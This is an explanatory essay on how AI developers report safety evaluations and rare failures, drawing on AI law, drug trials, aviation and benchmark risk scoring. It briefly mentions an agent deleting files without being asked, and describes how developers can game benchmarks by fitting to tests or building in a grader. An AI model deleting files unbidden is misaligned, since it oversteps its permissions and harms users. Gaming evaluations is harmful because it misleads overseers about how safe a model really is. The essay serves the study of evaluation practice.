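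In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues also address rare failures. They expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than typical behaviour. A high score on these tests means that the model knows how to do something harmful.

A maximum score is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run reaches 68.8%. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance of at least one run scoring that high is about 4% in ten runs and 36% in 100. STREAM gives full credit only to reports that state the number of runs, so that readers can take this into account.

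It encourages companies to plot all their results but doesn't require it. It also covers only how clearly a company reports its tests, so a report on a badly designed test can still get full marks. Because it concerns what a model can do, it doesn't cover failures such as an agent occasionally deleting files without being asked.

### Laws and codes in Europe, California and New York

Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both within the test and in the real world. The code also calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of the large-scale harms it covers, which takes more than an average.

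Under the code, companies send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but if one run in 100 goes badly wrong, they will include no such run about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more. The code doesn't require companies to report a measure of the worst outcomes, or an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures, and the public gets a summary at most.

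California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

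New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law specifies how to report test results. A developer could comply with both and still publish only averages and win rates, without severity counts, numbers of tests or a list of new failures. The incident rules can reveal a rare failure, but only after it has happened, and only if it is serious enough. Under California's definitions, bad medical advice that killed one user would probably not count as a critical incident.

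### Drug trials and aircraft

Drug regulators have dealt with multiple targets for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the intersection–union rule to drugs that must improve every one of several outcomes in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). For instance, a new treatment for migraine attacks normally has to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, and a large effect on pain can't make up for failing to relieve the other symptom.

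Those rules mostly concern benefits. For a specific harm, the FDA has used a condition much like the pharmacy's. In 2008, after a study had linked one diabetes drug to heart attacks, the FDA told companies to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before a new diabetes drug could be approved, and a 30% increase afterwards, however well the drug controlled blood sugar.

The condition was expensive because it required trials with thousands of patients. These trials found no increase in heart attacks, and in 2020 the FDA moved to replace the requirement. But the large samples needed for one critical target also revealed effects that nobody had made a target. The drug saxagliptin led to more hospital admissions for heart failure, and another drug, empagliflozin, reduced cardiovascular deaths.

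Aviation regulators sort failures by their consequences. The Princeton University comment recommends a similar approach for AI, with reliability thresholds informing deployment decisions. For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows about one major failure in 100,000 flight hours and one hazardous failure in 10 million, but only one catastrophic failure in a billion. The FAA also prohibits designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

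Nobody could verify the strictest of these limits by testing. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. This doesn't work for software, which has no wear rate, so the FAA requires developers to follow stricter methods when they build and check software whose failure would do more harm.

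AI models are even less suited to such calculations, because nobody can break them down into parts with known failure rates. A second copy of the same model is also a poor backup, because both copies tend to fail on the same input. Evaluators can still borrow the idea of setting a separate limit for each level of severity. At the highest level, tests can't show that the failure rate is low enough, so evaluators have to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as a human who approves every irreversible action.

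### When the benchmark itself fails

Full disclosure does not fix a bad test. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 benchmarks for language models and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 countermeasures. They turned the list into BenchRisk, a score for benchmarks.

Each problem starts with a severity *s* between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1. A countermeasure reduces the likelihood by a share *a*, the severity by a share *b*, or both, and the benchmark earns the risk that its countermeasures remove:

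$$\text{points}=s-s\prod_{m}(1-a_m)(1-b_m)$$

One problem is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. This problem has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

McGregor and colleagues add up the points in five areas, convert them to a scale from 0 to 100, and publish the lowest area next to the mean. The lowest area often changes the picture:

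| Benchmark | Mean | Lowest | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 74 | 51 | Comprehensiveness |
| ARC-AGI (private version) | 61 | 44 | Comprehensiveness |
| WinoGrande | 51 | 4 | Longevity |
| BBQ | 49 | 0 | Longevity |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 43 | 24 | Comprehensiveness |

Longevity is how well a benchmark keeps its value as developers get to know it. BBQ, the test of social bias, scores zero on longevity because its questions and answers are public. Someone who saw only BBQ's mean score of 49 would think it about as reliable as WinoGrande and more reliable than BIG-Bench Hard, which has no score close to zero in any area.

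Comprehensiveness is the main concern for rare failures. Of the 26 benchmarks, 16 did nothing to counteract the problem that the task was too broad for their questions to cover. A benchmark that claims to measure "safety" with a few thousand prompts will leave most kinds of rare failure untested. McGregor and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers state exactly which area their benchmark covers.

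The list of problems is probably more useful than the ranking, because there are reasons for some caution about the scores. Some of the researchers helped build AILuminate, which ranked first, and much of the list grew out of problems they noticed while working on it. They acknowledge that this probably favours the benchmarks they examined early. The severities are expert guesses, and when five reviewers scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures.

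### Noisy results for the worst targets

Developers can reasonably object to publishing more, partly because figures for the worst targets are noisy. Suppose two systems are equally good on 100 independent targets, and each measured difference has a standard error of two points. By chance, the new system will appear about five points worse on its worst target. A newspaper could mistakenly report this as a dangerous decline.

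The remedy is to test the worst few targets again on new cases and publish both results. A loss will recur in the second test if it was real and average zero if it was luck. This takes far fewer new cases than enlarging the whole test, since only a handful of targets need them.

### Training for the test

Another objection is that developers will train their models to pass any condition they know about. Such training can help customers, for example if the pharmacy's developer learns that drug interactions are a critical target and trains the model to handle them better. It does harm when the model learns the particular test questions, or when the developer neglects everything that isn't on the list.

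Keeping the questions private while publishing their subject deals with much of this. In 2026 NIST launched a program that does this, starting with models that process both images and text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program doesn't expose models to the test data in advance.

The grader may need to stay private too. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer who has AILuminate's grader could build it into a chatbot and block every response it marks as unsafe. The chatbot would get a perfect score, but dangerous responses the grader fails to recognise would still reach users.

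Private tests also become less reliable with use, though more slowly. Over four years, competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and its designers came to think the systems had adapted to it. Even someone who sees only scores can fit a system to the test by keeping whichever changes happen to raise them. Evaluators therefore need to limit attempts and replace the questions from time to time.

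Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions or to repeat the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of questions, retire them from the test, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest.

### Details too dangerous to publish

A transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent shouldn't be public, and publishing a table of which kind of attack works best against a model's safeguards is risky too, because both could help attackers. But this is rarely a reason to withhold the number of failures. An attacker would learn very little from knowing that a model had three severe failures in 20,000 tests.

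McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave the details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement has to be specific to be of much use. An auditor who confirms that the company counted every severe failure, and that there were three, tells readers more than one who calls the tests rigorous.

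Some companies have begun to give outsiders this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety information, partly because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore started giving a team from the non-profit METR access similar to its employees' access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

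Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. For a claim like "better on 95 of 100 targets", an evaluator with full access could check when the developer fixed the list, whether it ran other targets and dropped them, and what happened in the worst cases. Apollo, which carries out such evaluations itself, warns that they may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on what the company does next.
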